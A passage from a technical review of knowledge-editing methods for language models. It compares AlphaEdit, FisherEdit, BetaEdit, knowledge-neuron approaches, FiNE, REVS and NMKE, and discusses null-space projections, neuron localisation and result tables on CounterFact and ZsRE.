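Multiplying a key by *P* removes the part that lies along the discarded directions. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, an edit of the form *DP* would leave the block's output unchanged for every key in the sample. Directions with zero eigenvalues form the null space of the sampled keys.

For the two neurons that always fire together, the directions are (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 2, and (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0. AlphaEdit keeps only the second. Projecting the key (1, 0) onto it gives (0.5, −0.5), and scaling this up to produce a change of 1 gives the edit (1, −1). AlphaEdit could not store a new fact with the key (1, 1), because that key's projection is zero. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, in which the projection weakens an edit if much of its key lies in heavily used directions.

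The strictness of the 0.01 threshold varies between models. If one model's activations were ten times as large as another's, its eigenvalues would be 100 times as large, and the same threshold would forbid more directions.

AlphaEdit chooses *D* to minimise three terms:

‖*DPK*₁ − *R*‖² + ‖*DP*‖² + ‖*DPK*ₚ‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second penalises large weight changes. The third protects facts that the editor has already inserted, because its *K*ₚ contains the keys of all earlier edits.

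Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. Each cell of the table gives the result for MEMIT and then for AlphaEdit, except in the last column, which gives the score on neighbouring facts before any edits.

| Model | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts | Neighbouring facts before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% / 98.9% | 64.7% / 94.2% | 51.6% / 67.9% | 89.5% |
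| GPT-J | 98.6% / 99.8% | 95.5% / 96.4% | 63.6% / 75.5% | 83.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7% / 99.5% | 85.8% / 94.0% | 60.5% / 66.4% | 78.5% |

These scores count an answer as correct if the model prefers it to one alternative, so a ruined model could score about 50%. By that standard, MEMIT had nearly ruined Llama-3-8B. With AlphaEdit, the same model kept its original scores on six general language tests even after 3,000 edits, but it still lost more than 21 points on neighbouring facts.

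The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because AlphaEdit also penalises large changes and protects earlier edits. Fang and colleagues give MEMIT's formula with a term for earlier edits, but the original formula lacks that term, and they say they ran the other methods from each method's original code.

### How much does the projection contribute?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's projection matrix *P* barely changes most edits to Llama-3-8B, because only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in a block exceed the usual threshold. When they switched off the projection and kept the rest of AlphaEdit, the scores on edited prompts, rephrasings and neighbouring facts stayed about the same over most of the range of penalty strengths.

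The penalty on large changes mattered much more. With a strength of 10⁻⁵, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude during the run, but at 10⁻³ and above they stayed bounded. The exact strength made little difference between 10⁻³ and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by less than 1 point in Llama-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B and by 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold, which rules out more directions. The edits then preserved neighbouring facts better, but they succeeded less often and carried over to fewer rephrasings. The keys of new facts also have components along heavily used directions, so ruling out those directions removes some of what distinguishes the new fact.

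Yang and colleagues return to measuring how heavily each weight is used. Their method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and replaces the even penalty on large changes with one like that in elastic weight consolidation, which they base on the empirical Fisher information of each outgoing weight. Unlike *C*, this measure includes information about the outputs, but it ignores which neurons fire together.

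After 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit averaged 88.8 over the three scores, while AlphaEdit and an equal penalty on every weight both averaged 87.7. Most of FisherEdit's advantage over the equal penalty came from neighbouring facts, where FisherEdit scored 75.7% and the equal penalty scored 72.2%. Giving the most important 1% of weights only a typical penalty removed about half of this advantage.

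However, the score depends on the order of the edits. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them three times, FisherEdit averaged only 73.9% on neighbouring facts, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 73.8%. The equal penalty's 72.2% comes from a single run, so its true disadvantage may be smaller than 3.5 points. With about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, measuring how heavily each direction is used seems to add a few points at most if the method already limits the size of each change and protects earlier edits.

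### Protecting earlier edits

Earlier edits also use directions in the model, but a background sample taken before editing can't capture that use. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) tested how much this matters by inserting CounterFact facts one at a time instead of in batches. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B that ignored earlier ones, the model gave none of the new answers and scored 10.0 on MMLU. When each edit also took the keys of earlier edits into account, the model gave 95.6% of the new answers and scored 59.8 on MMLU.

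Liu and colleagues tested whether any extra restraint would have the same effect. They doubled MEMIT's λ in one run, and in another they replaced the earlier edits' keys with the keys of randomly chosen subjects. Both changes slowed the growth of the weight change, but the edits worked noticeably less well. This is better evidence for measuring use by direction than the comparison between AlphaEdit and MEMIT, because the random keys add restraint in the wrong directions. However, it mainly concerns whether the inserted facts survive.

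Protecting earlier edits also preserves general ability. Liu and colleagues prove that it keeps the total weight change smaller, provided that successive edits don't work against one another. Each edit avoids the directions of earlier ones, so the changes overlap less. If 2,000 changes of length 1 are perpendicular, their sum has length √2,000, or about 45, compared with 2,000 if they all point in the same direction.

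They also found that AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate. *C* usually has no eigenvalue equal to zero, because every direction gets at least a little use. AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a small threshold as if they were zero, so each edit slightly changes the outputs for the sampled keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, these changes kept growing and were often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit ignores the disturbance along directions below the threshold, which MEMIT still counts.

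BetaEdit extends AlphaEdit by restoring MEMIT's penalty for disturbing background keys and by recalculating the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the facts inserted so far. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the model produced the new answer. All three methods protect earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
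| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 300 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

Two models still worked after 5,000 edits with MEMIT but not with AlphaEdit, while AlphaEdit did better in GPT-J. The large gain that Fang and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't hold when MEMIT also protects earlier edits and the facts are added one at a time. Liu and colleagues also use a stricter test of success than Fang and colleagues, requiring the new answer to be the model's top choice.

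In Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit needed both the penalty and the recalculated projection. After 5,000 edits, its success rate was zero without the penalty, and also zero with the penalty but a projection calculated only once. MEMIT, which has the penalty but no projection, reached 87.1%. A fixed projection may therefore do harm over a long run of edits, although the strength of the penalty may have differed between MEMIT and BetaEdit.

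### When the free directions run out

An editor can protect only a limited number of facts in this way. A block with *n* neurons has *n* perpendicular directions, and each new fact with an independent key uses up one of them. A block in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, so after at most 14,336 such facts, a new edit can no longer leave every earlier edit in the block exactly intact, even if no directions are reserved for background text.

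BetaEdit's results in Llama-3-8B get worse well before this point. Fewer edits succeed, and the share of neighbouring facts that the model answers correctly falls from about 22% before editing to 19.0% after 300 edits, 15.1% after 5,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. Either a shortage of free directions or a slow build-up of small leaks would produce this pattern.

Facts with similar keys interfere with each other after far fewer edits. Liu and colleagues took the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the last token of the subject. Even when earlier edits were protected, success in Llama-3-8B after 300 edits fell from 96.8% to 54.7%, and after 2,000 edits it was zero.

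Two facts about the same subject are an extreme case. ROME calculates the key from the subject's name, so the Eiffel Tower has the same key whether the edit concerns its city or its architect. If an editor has changed the tower's city to Rome and now protects that key exactly, later edits can't change the output for the key, so the editor can't store a new architect there. Liu and colleagues say that their method handles several edits to one subject badly.

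### What the background sample leaves out

*C* can only protect directions that appear in the sample. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit calculates its null space once, from a fixed sample of knowledge. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite sample makes the projection only approximate. It also describes EvoEdit, which updates the null space as editing proceeds. Updating the null space for new edits doesn't add old knowledge that the sample missed.

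Even a perfectly representative sample would leave rare facts unprotected, because an eigenvalue reflects a direction's total use. Suppose the threshold of 0.01 applies to the average squared activation per token, and some direction has an activation of 10 whenever a text mentions Icelandic place names. If this happens on one token in a million, its average squared activation is 10² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold. AlphaEdit therefore counts the direction as free, but the activation multiplies any edit along it by ten in those texts. AlphaEdit would protect the direction only if it were active on more than one token in 10,000.

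FisherEdit appears to work with very little background text. With 50 MMLU questions as background text instead of 1,000, its average score fell only from 88.7 to 87.9. But that score covers only the edited facts and their neighbours, so it doesn't measure whether 50 questions are enough to protect rare knowledge elsewhere in the model.

The kind of text in the sample may matter more than the amount. After the CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit had noticeably reduced scores on HumanEval, a test of writing Python programs, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. FisherEdit kept both stable. AlphaEdit's sample comes from Wikipedia, which contains little program code, so directions needed mainly for code could easily look unused. FisherEdit's sample of exam questions resembles GPQA, but it isn't much closer to HumanEval than Wikipedia is,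 so the choice of text can't explain everything. Repeating the AlphaEdit run with code added to the sample would show how much of the loss on HumanEval came from the missing code.

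## Can the neurons that carry one fact be found, and should the edit go there?

ROME, MEMIT and their successors measure how the model uses a layer on ordinary text. Other methods look for the neurons that the model uses to recall a particular fact, and change only those. Researchers can find such neurons, and editing them helps the model give the new answer when the subject is called by another name. But in a direct test in *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), editing randomly chosen neurons preserved other facts almost as well.

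### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind single facts in BERT-base, which fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons by

attribution = *ā* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*ā*) dα

Here *ā* is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt. *P*′(*z*) is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with the activation when the activation equals *z*. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. In practice, Dai and colleagues raised the activation in 20 equal steps.

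This avoids the problem that gradients are small for well-learned facts. In the earlier example, removing one neuron lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.20, a drop of 0.79. Using twenty steps from zero gives an estimate of 0.77, while multiplying the activation by a single gradient gives only 0.06.

If only one neuron changes at a time, the integral is exactly the drop in probability from switching that neuron off. But computing it this way would take 36,864 × 20 gradients per prompt, and Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Their program therefore probably scales all the neurons in a layer together, which takes only 12 × 20 gradients per prompt. In that case, a neuron's attribution also depends on the reduced activations of the other neurons in its layer.

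A neuron with a high attribution score may be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the fact. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest attribution, then kept only those selected for more than 70% of the phrasings. They adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The average of 4.13 therefore largely reflects the procedure and isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

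For comparison, they ran the same procedure with plain activation in place of attribution.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability with the neurons off | −29.0% | −1.5% |
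| Change with their activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Ranking neurons by activation mostly finds ones that are active on every input, and the answer hardly depends on them. Ranking by attribution finds neurons that matter more for the particular fact, but they account for only part of it. When they are turned off, the correct answer keeps about 71% of its probability.

Dai and colleagues then edited ten facts for each of 34 relations. They left out neurons that many facts with the same relation shared, which has the same purpose as the background term in TF-IDF. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the outgoing weights of each remaining neuron and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

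This control doesn't show whether the selected neurons carry the fact or are just active. Most randomly chosen neurons are probably almost inactive on any one prompt, so changing their outgoing weights would have little effect. A stricter control would use random neurons with equally large activations.

The same method can erase a whole relation. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues set the outgoing weights of the 20 most frequently identified neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised it by only 1.1% on other relations. Erasing places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and by 10.1% on others.

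### Does an edit work best where the fact is?

An edit could succeed in one part of a model even if the fact is stored in another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined this using causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used to choose the layer that ROME edits.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. ROME and MEMIT successfully edit this model between layers 4 and 9, but many facts seemed to be elsewhere, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and measured

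rewrite score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) ÷ (1 − *p*_before)

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model holds them, an edit should score higher at a layer with a strong tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

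Part of the explanation may be that nearly all the edits succeeded. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. This doesn't account for their other experiments, which used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and make other changes. Across these experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing could have explained much more, but it added at most 3.2 points. The results were similar when they scored rephrased prompts or neighbouring facts.

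A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream. If several layers together raise the score for "Paris" by 6, an edit in another layer that raises the score for "Rome" by 12 will change the answer without changing the weights behind "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others.

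They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others. They tested whole layers, so it remains open whether a measure for individual neurons would be a better guide to where to edit.

### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the search for knowledge neurons also turns up neurons for grammar. They ran the search in BERT on sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical. One neuron had high attributions for both singular words, "this" and "that", and another for both plural words, "these" and "those".

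The search again adjusted its threshold until it returned between two and five neurons, so their small number is largely a result of the procedure. But the procedure doesn't account for the clean division between singular and plural, so the method can find neurons with a consistent role unrelated to facts. Setting such neurons to zero shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word was more likely.

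Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights hold "token expression patterns", which make certain words likely after others, and that these patterns don't count as knowledge. Dai and colleagues' edit fits this description, since it directly adds the vector of a particular word.

They also applied two stricter tests to ROME. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country's capital is Rome. If an edit changes what the model says treats a toothache, its answer for tooth pain should change too. ROME failed both tests. The failure on reversed facts is unsurprising, because ROME changes a layer's output for the key of "Canada", and a prompt about Rome produces a different key.

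Editing specific neurons may still work, but these results suggest testing each edit on more than one phrasing of the fact, because a neuron that makes the right word more likely may have no connection to the rest of the fact.

### Editing about 20 neurons

Pan and colleagues respond to Hase and colleagues by arguing that causal tracing isn't precise enough. Their method, FiNE, ranks individual neurons by

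contribution = *a* × (*u* · *v*)

where *a* is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, *v* holds its outgoing weights, and *u* is the vector that converts the residual stream into a score for the old answer. In the toy case from the beginning, this gives 6 for neuron B and only 0.1 for neuron A.

This score takes one forward pass to compute, and it doesn't shrink when the model is already confident, because it measures a neuron's effect on the answer's score before that score is converted to a probability. But it counts only direct effects. It leaves out, for example, how an early neuron helps the model recognise the Eiffel Tower so that later layers can produce "Paris". It also assigns a high contribution to a neuron that raises the scores of all cities equally, even though that neuron doesn't help the model choose Paris over Rome.

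FiNE also leaves out attention. The final score for a token is a sum of terms from the token vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the attention blocks, and FiNE ranks only the feed-forward terms. If attention heads carry the old answer to the end of the prompt, they still do so after the edit, and the edited neurons have to outweigh them. Hase and colleagues note that both kinds of block can have large tracing effects, although editing feed-forward weights worked better in earlier experiments. Niu and colleagues found that the two divide the work less regularly than Meng and colleagues had proposed.

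For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the five neurons with the highest contributions, excluding those in the last three layers. This gives about 20 neurons per fact in GPT-J. FiNE then learns a vector to add to each neuron's outgoing weights, and stops once the new answer's probability reaches 0.9.

Pan and colleagues compared the method with ROME and MEMIT on false facts based on Wikidata, a public database. They also tested the same method with random neurons in place of the selected ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the edited prompts, on prompts that use another name for the subject, and on other facts about the same subject, which the edit should not change.

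| Model | Method | Edited prompts | Other names | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
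| Llama-2-7B | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

FiNE preserved other facts far better than ROME or MEMIT, but so did the version that edited random neurons. Most of this protection therefore comes from something other than which neurons are edited, such as how few are edited or how FiNE trains the change. Choosing the right neurons mainly raised the rate at which the edit carried over to other names for the subject, by 11 to 30 percentage points.

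Editing random neurons in GPT-J may look safer than it is, because fewer of those edits succeeded and a failed edit changes little. The comparison is fairest in Llama-3-8B, where every edit succeeded with both selected and random neurons. Editing the selected neurons there preserved 6.4 points more of the other facts, so choosing the location may also modestly improve locality.

In the same experiments, models edited with the original knowledge-neuron method gave the new answer 17% to 21% of the time, slightly less often than before any edit (22% to 27%). The method's fixed word-vector update may be part of the reason, since FiNE trains the update for each fact until it works.

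### Which layer, and which other facts?

Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama-2-7B. In every row of the following table, at least 99% of the edits succeeded on their own prompts. The last column gives the percentage of original answers that the model still produced for relations with several correct answers, such as a person's occupations.

| Neurons chosen from | Other names | Other facts about the subject | Other valid answers |
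|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 64.1 |
| Layer 15 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| Layer 20 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 68.6 |
| Layer 25 | 85.8 | 95.4 | 72.9 |
| Any layer but the last three | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 |

ROME also edits layer 5 of this model, so the first row compares the two methods at the same layer. FiNE did about as well as ROME on other names (73.7% against 72.2%) but preserved many more of the other facts (80.2% against 49.1%).

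These results partly support Hase and colleagues. The choice of layer matters, but an editor can use the same good layer for every fact, and choosing layers separately for each fact added little, even with a neuron-level measure. When editors used FiNE's scores to choose the layers, the edits carried over to other names 2.5 points better than with layer 20 alone. The edits preserved about as many other facts about the subject, but fewer of the other valid answers.

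The locality test also favours FiNE. Nearly all the prompts keep the subject and change the relation, with only 0.9% changing the subject. ROME is known to be weak on prompts that keep the subject because its key depends on the subject's name. In one example, after an edit changes the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, the model edited by ROME also gives her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while the model edited by FiNE still gives Seattle.

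The test barely measures the effect on different subjects that share the old answer, which Meng and colleagues consider the most likely to be harmed by an edit. FiNE may well do poorly on these subjects. To change the citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde from India, it selects neurons in GPT-J that promote words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India". The model probably uses the same neurons for many other Indian people, but FiNE doesn't check how active the neurons are on other text. A background term like the one in the score adapted from EngramEdit's bound would account for that activity.

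The results for larger numbers of edits are weak evidence of such interference. GPT-J still worked with up to 800 FiNE edits at once, whereas ROME edits caused trouble at 100. But FiNE did worse with many edits than with one, and on several measures it only roughly matched MEMIT.

FiNE also reduces fluency, a score that falls when the model repeats itself. In GPT-J, the score was 612 before editing, 546 after FiNE and 600 after ROME. When Pan and colleagues let FiNE change the last three layers, it fell to 451.

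FiNE partly answers the objection from Niu and colleagues. Its edits carry over to other names about 90% of the time, which suggests they aren't tied to one exact wording. But they rarely update facts that should change as a logical consequence. Editing raised scores on those facts only from 14.8% to 17.5% for GPT-J, from 26.1% to 28.8% for Llama-2 and from 21.7% to 22.4% for Llama-3. A method that leaves the weights alone and supplies relevant examples in the prompt scored 59.0%, 70.2% and 41.3%, respectively. So the models can draw some of these conclusions when the information is in the prompt, but changing a few neurons doesn't provide it in a form they can use the same way.

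### Finding neurons in order to remove information

The location of an edit might matter more for removing a fact than for replacing it, because an edit that overrides a fact can leave the old information in the weights. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) removes memorised email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers from GPT-J and Llama-3-8B.

In each relevant layer, their method lists the neurons with the highest activations on the prompt (1,000 of them in Llama-3-8B) and selects those whose outgoing weights most strongly promote a token of the sensitive text. It then changes those weights so that the token ranks far lower. Either criterion alone can mislead, because a highly active neuron may promote unrelated words, and a neuron that promotes the right token may be inactive on the prompt.

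Ashuach and colleagues report that combining a neuron's activation and its association with the token works better than using either alone, using the gradient-based attribution of Dai and colleagues, or choosing neurons at random. This comparison tests the selection rules directly and supports measuring both how active a neuron is and what it promotes. FiNE multiplies the same two quantities.

The comparison favors rules that select neurons promoting the token directly, though. The edit lowers a token's rank in a neuron's own outgoing weights, so it can only work on those neurons. Attribution can also select neurons that act through later layers, and this edit wouldn't remove their effect. A rule that does badly here might do better with an edit that trains the change, as FiNE does.

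REVS did better overall than six other removal methods. For Llama-3-8B, Ashuach and colleagues gave each method a single score out of 100, which combined how well it removed the targeted items with how well other memorised items survived. REVS scored 89.6 on social security numbers, compared with 37.0 for the next best method. The corresponding scores were 62.4 and 50.3 on email addresses, and 44.3 and 28.0 on web addresses.

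The damage to similar items was still considerable. After 50 email addresses were removed, the model reproduced only 65.7% of the other email addresses it had memorised. For web addresses, the figure was 30.9%. Removing the email addresses lowered the model's MMLU score only from 62.2 to 61.8, so a broad test of ability can miss the loss of a third of the most similar memories, even when at most 45 neurons per layer are edited.

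They also checked whether the old information could still be read inside the model, by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores and looking for the removed tokens among the top and bottom 100. They combined the results of this attack and two related ones into a resistance score. On email addresses in GPT-J, REVS scored 83.5 and a version of MEMIT adapted for removal scored 80.7. This gap is small given how specifically REVS searches for the neurons involved.

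Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't help erase facts either, but they judged erasure by the model's final answer. That answer can change whether an edit removes the information or only outweighs it, so the two results don't conflict.

### Thousands of edits

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, use neuron scores to limit the damage from long runs of edits. Their method, NMKE, calculates an AlphaEdit update for a whole layer and then sets the changes to some neurons to zero. To choose the neurons, it adds a multiple λ of each one's output to the residual stream and measures the effect on the answer:

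importance = log *p*(answer | *x* + λ*av*) − log *p*(answer | *x*)

Here *x* is the vector in the stream, and *av* is the neuron's activation times its outgoing weights. The method converts each vector directly into probabilities, so the score ignores later layers, as FiNE's does. But the score does account for competing answers, since a neuron that raises every token's logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

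NMKE scores each neuron's importance on several prompts and edits two kinds of neurons. "Knowledge-general" neurons have positive importance on many of the prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons have very high importance on at least one. For example, a neuron with importances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would rank high as general, and one with −0.1, 0 and 2 would rank high as specific. NMKE selects a larger share of neurons when the scores are more evenly spread.

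The table compares NMKE with AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct when ZsRE facts are inserted one at a time. Each cell gives the percentage scores for edited prompts, rephrasings and locality.

| Edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 / 98 / 97 | 93 / 90 / 95 |
| 1,000 | 93 / 84 / 58 | 95 / 85 / 77 |
| 2,000 | 32 / 28 / 6 | 94 / 85 / 71 |
| 5,000 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 86 / 74 / 59 |

AlphaEdit did better at first, but after 1,500 edits the model could no longer solve any of the GSM8K mathematics problems or HumanEval programming tasks. With NMKE, it still solved 40% of the mathematics problems after 5,000 edits.

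Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to edits gradually disrupting neurons unrelated to the edited facts. As evidence, they measured how far the outgoing weights moved after 2,000 edits. In layer 8, the weights moved less with NMKE than with AlphaEdit. The cosine similarity between the original and edited weights averaged 0.89 for NMKE and 0.64 for AlphaEdit, and the distance between them averaged 0.60 for NMKE and 1.29 for AlphaEdit.

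These measurements show that the changes accumulate and that the model with the larger changes fails. NMKE both restricts which neurons change and makes the total change smaller, so the measurements can't isolate changes to unrelated neurons as the cause of the failure. BetaEdit prevented a similar collapse in Llama-3-8B without selecting any neurons.

The advantage is also much smaller in models where AlphaEdit doesn't collapse. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's three scores were 89, 72 and 62, and NMKE's were 90, 70 and 65. In Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 92% to 96%, and success on rephrasings from 85% to 90%.

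### Does NMKE find the right neurons, or just freeze half of them?

NMKE's mask keeps about 6,072 to 7,320 neurons in each edited layer of Llama-3-8B, or 42% to 51% of the total. It therefore doesn't narrow a fact down to a few neurons, which is what FiNE tries to do. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random masks of the same size, so the benefit could come from freezing about half the neurons in each layer, regardless of which ones.

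Several of their other experiments are consistent with that. After 2,000 edits, success was 93% or 94% with each of the three importance scores they tried, while locality ranged from 71% to 77%. The score that needed the least computation gave the best locality. If choosing exactly the right neurons were essential, the choice of score would probably have made more difference.

They also tried scaling each neuron's change by its importance without freezing any neurons. This version used the same information about which neurons matter, and it worked well for 1,000 edits, but by 2,000 edits success had fallen to 72% and locality to 19%. Freezing some neurons completely therefore seems important.

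In another test, they edited only the neurons that counted as both general and specific, probably around a tenth of each layer. After 2,000 edits, success was 75% and locality was 80%. Editing the neurons that belonged to exactly one group gave 85% and 78%, and editing all of them gave 94% and 74%. Success rose and locality fell as they edited more neurons, which is what we would expect if only the number of neurons mattered.

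Masking can undo some of AlphaEdit's protection. In the earlier example of two neurons that always fire together, the edit (1, −1) didn't change the output on background text. If a mask freezes the second neuron, the edit becomes (1, 0) and the output changes by 1 on every background token. NMKE's good results suggest that this does little harm in practice, perhaps because, as Yang and colleagues found, the projection contributes little to AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B.

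Switching off neurons gives some evidence that the two groups differ. When Liu and colleagues switched off the ten most important general neurons in Llama-2-7B, its accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.2%. When they switched off the ten most important neurons specific to college biology, accuracy fell by only about two points. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.2% means the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers, and it did produce brackets and meaningless symbols. These general neurons seem necessary for producing any sensible text, so the test can't show that they store knowledge.

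When Liu and colleagues restricted NMKE to the general neurons, it preserved unrelated answers and programming ability especially well over 2,000 edits, despite how important these neurons are. The damage from removing a neuron poorly predicts the damage from editing it, because switching a neuron off removes its whole contribution on every text, whereas an edit adds a limited change to its outgoing weights.
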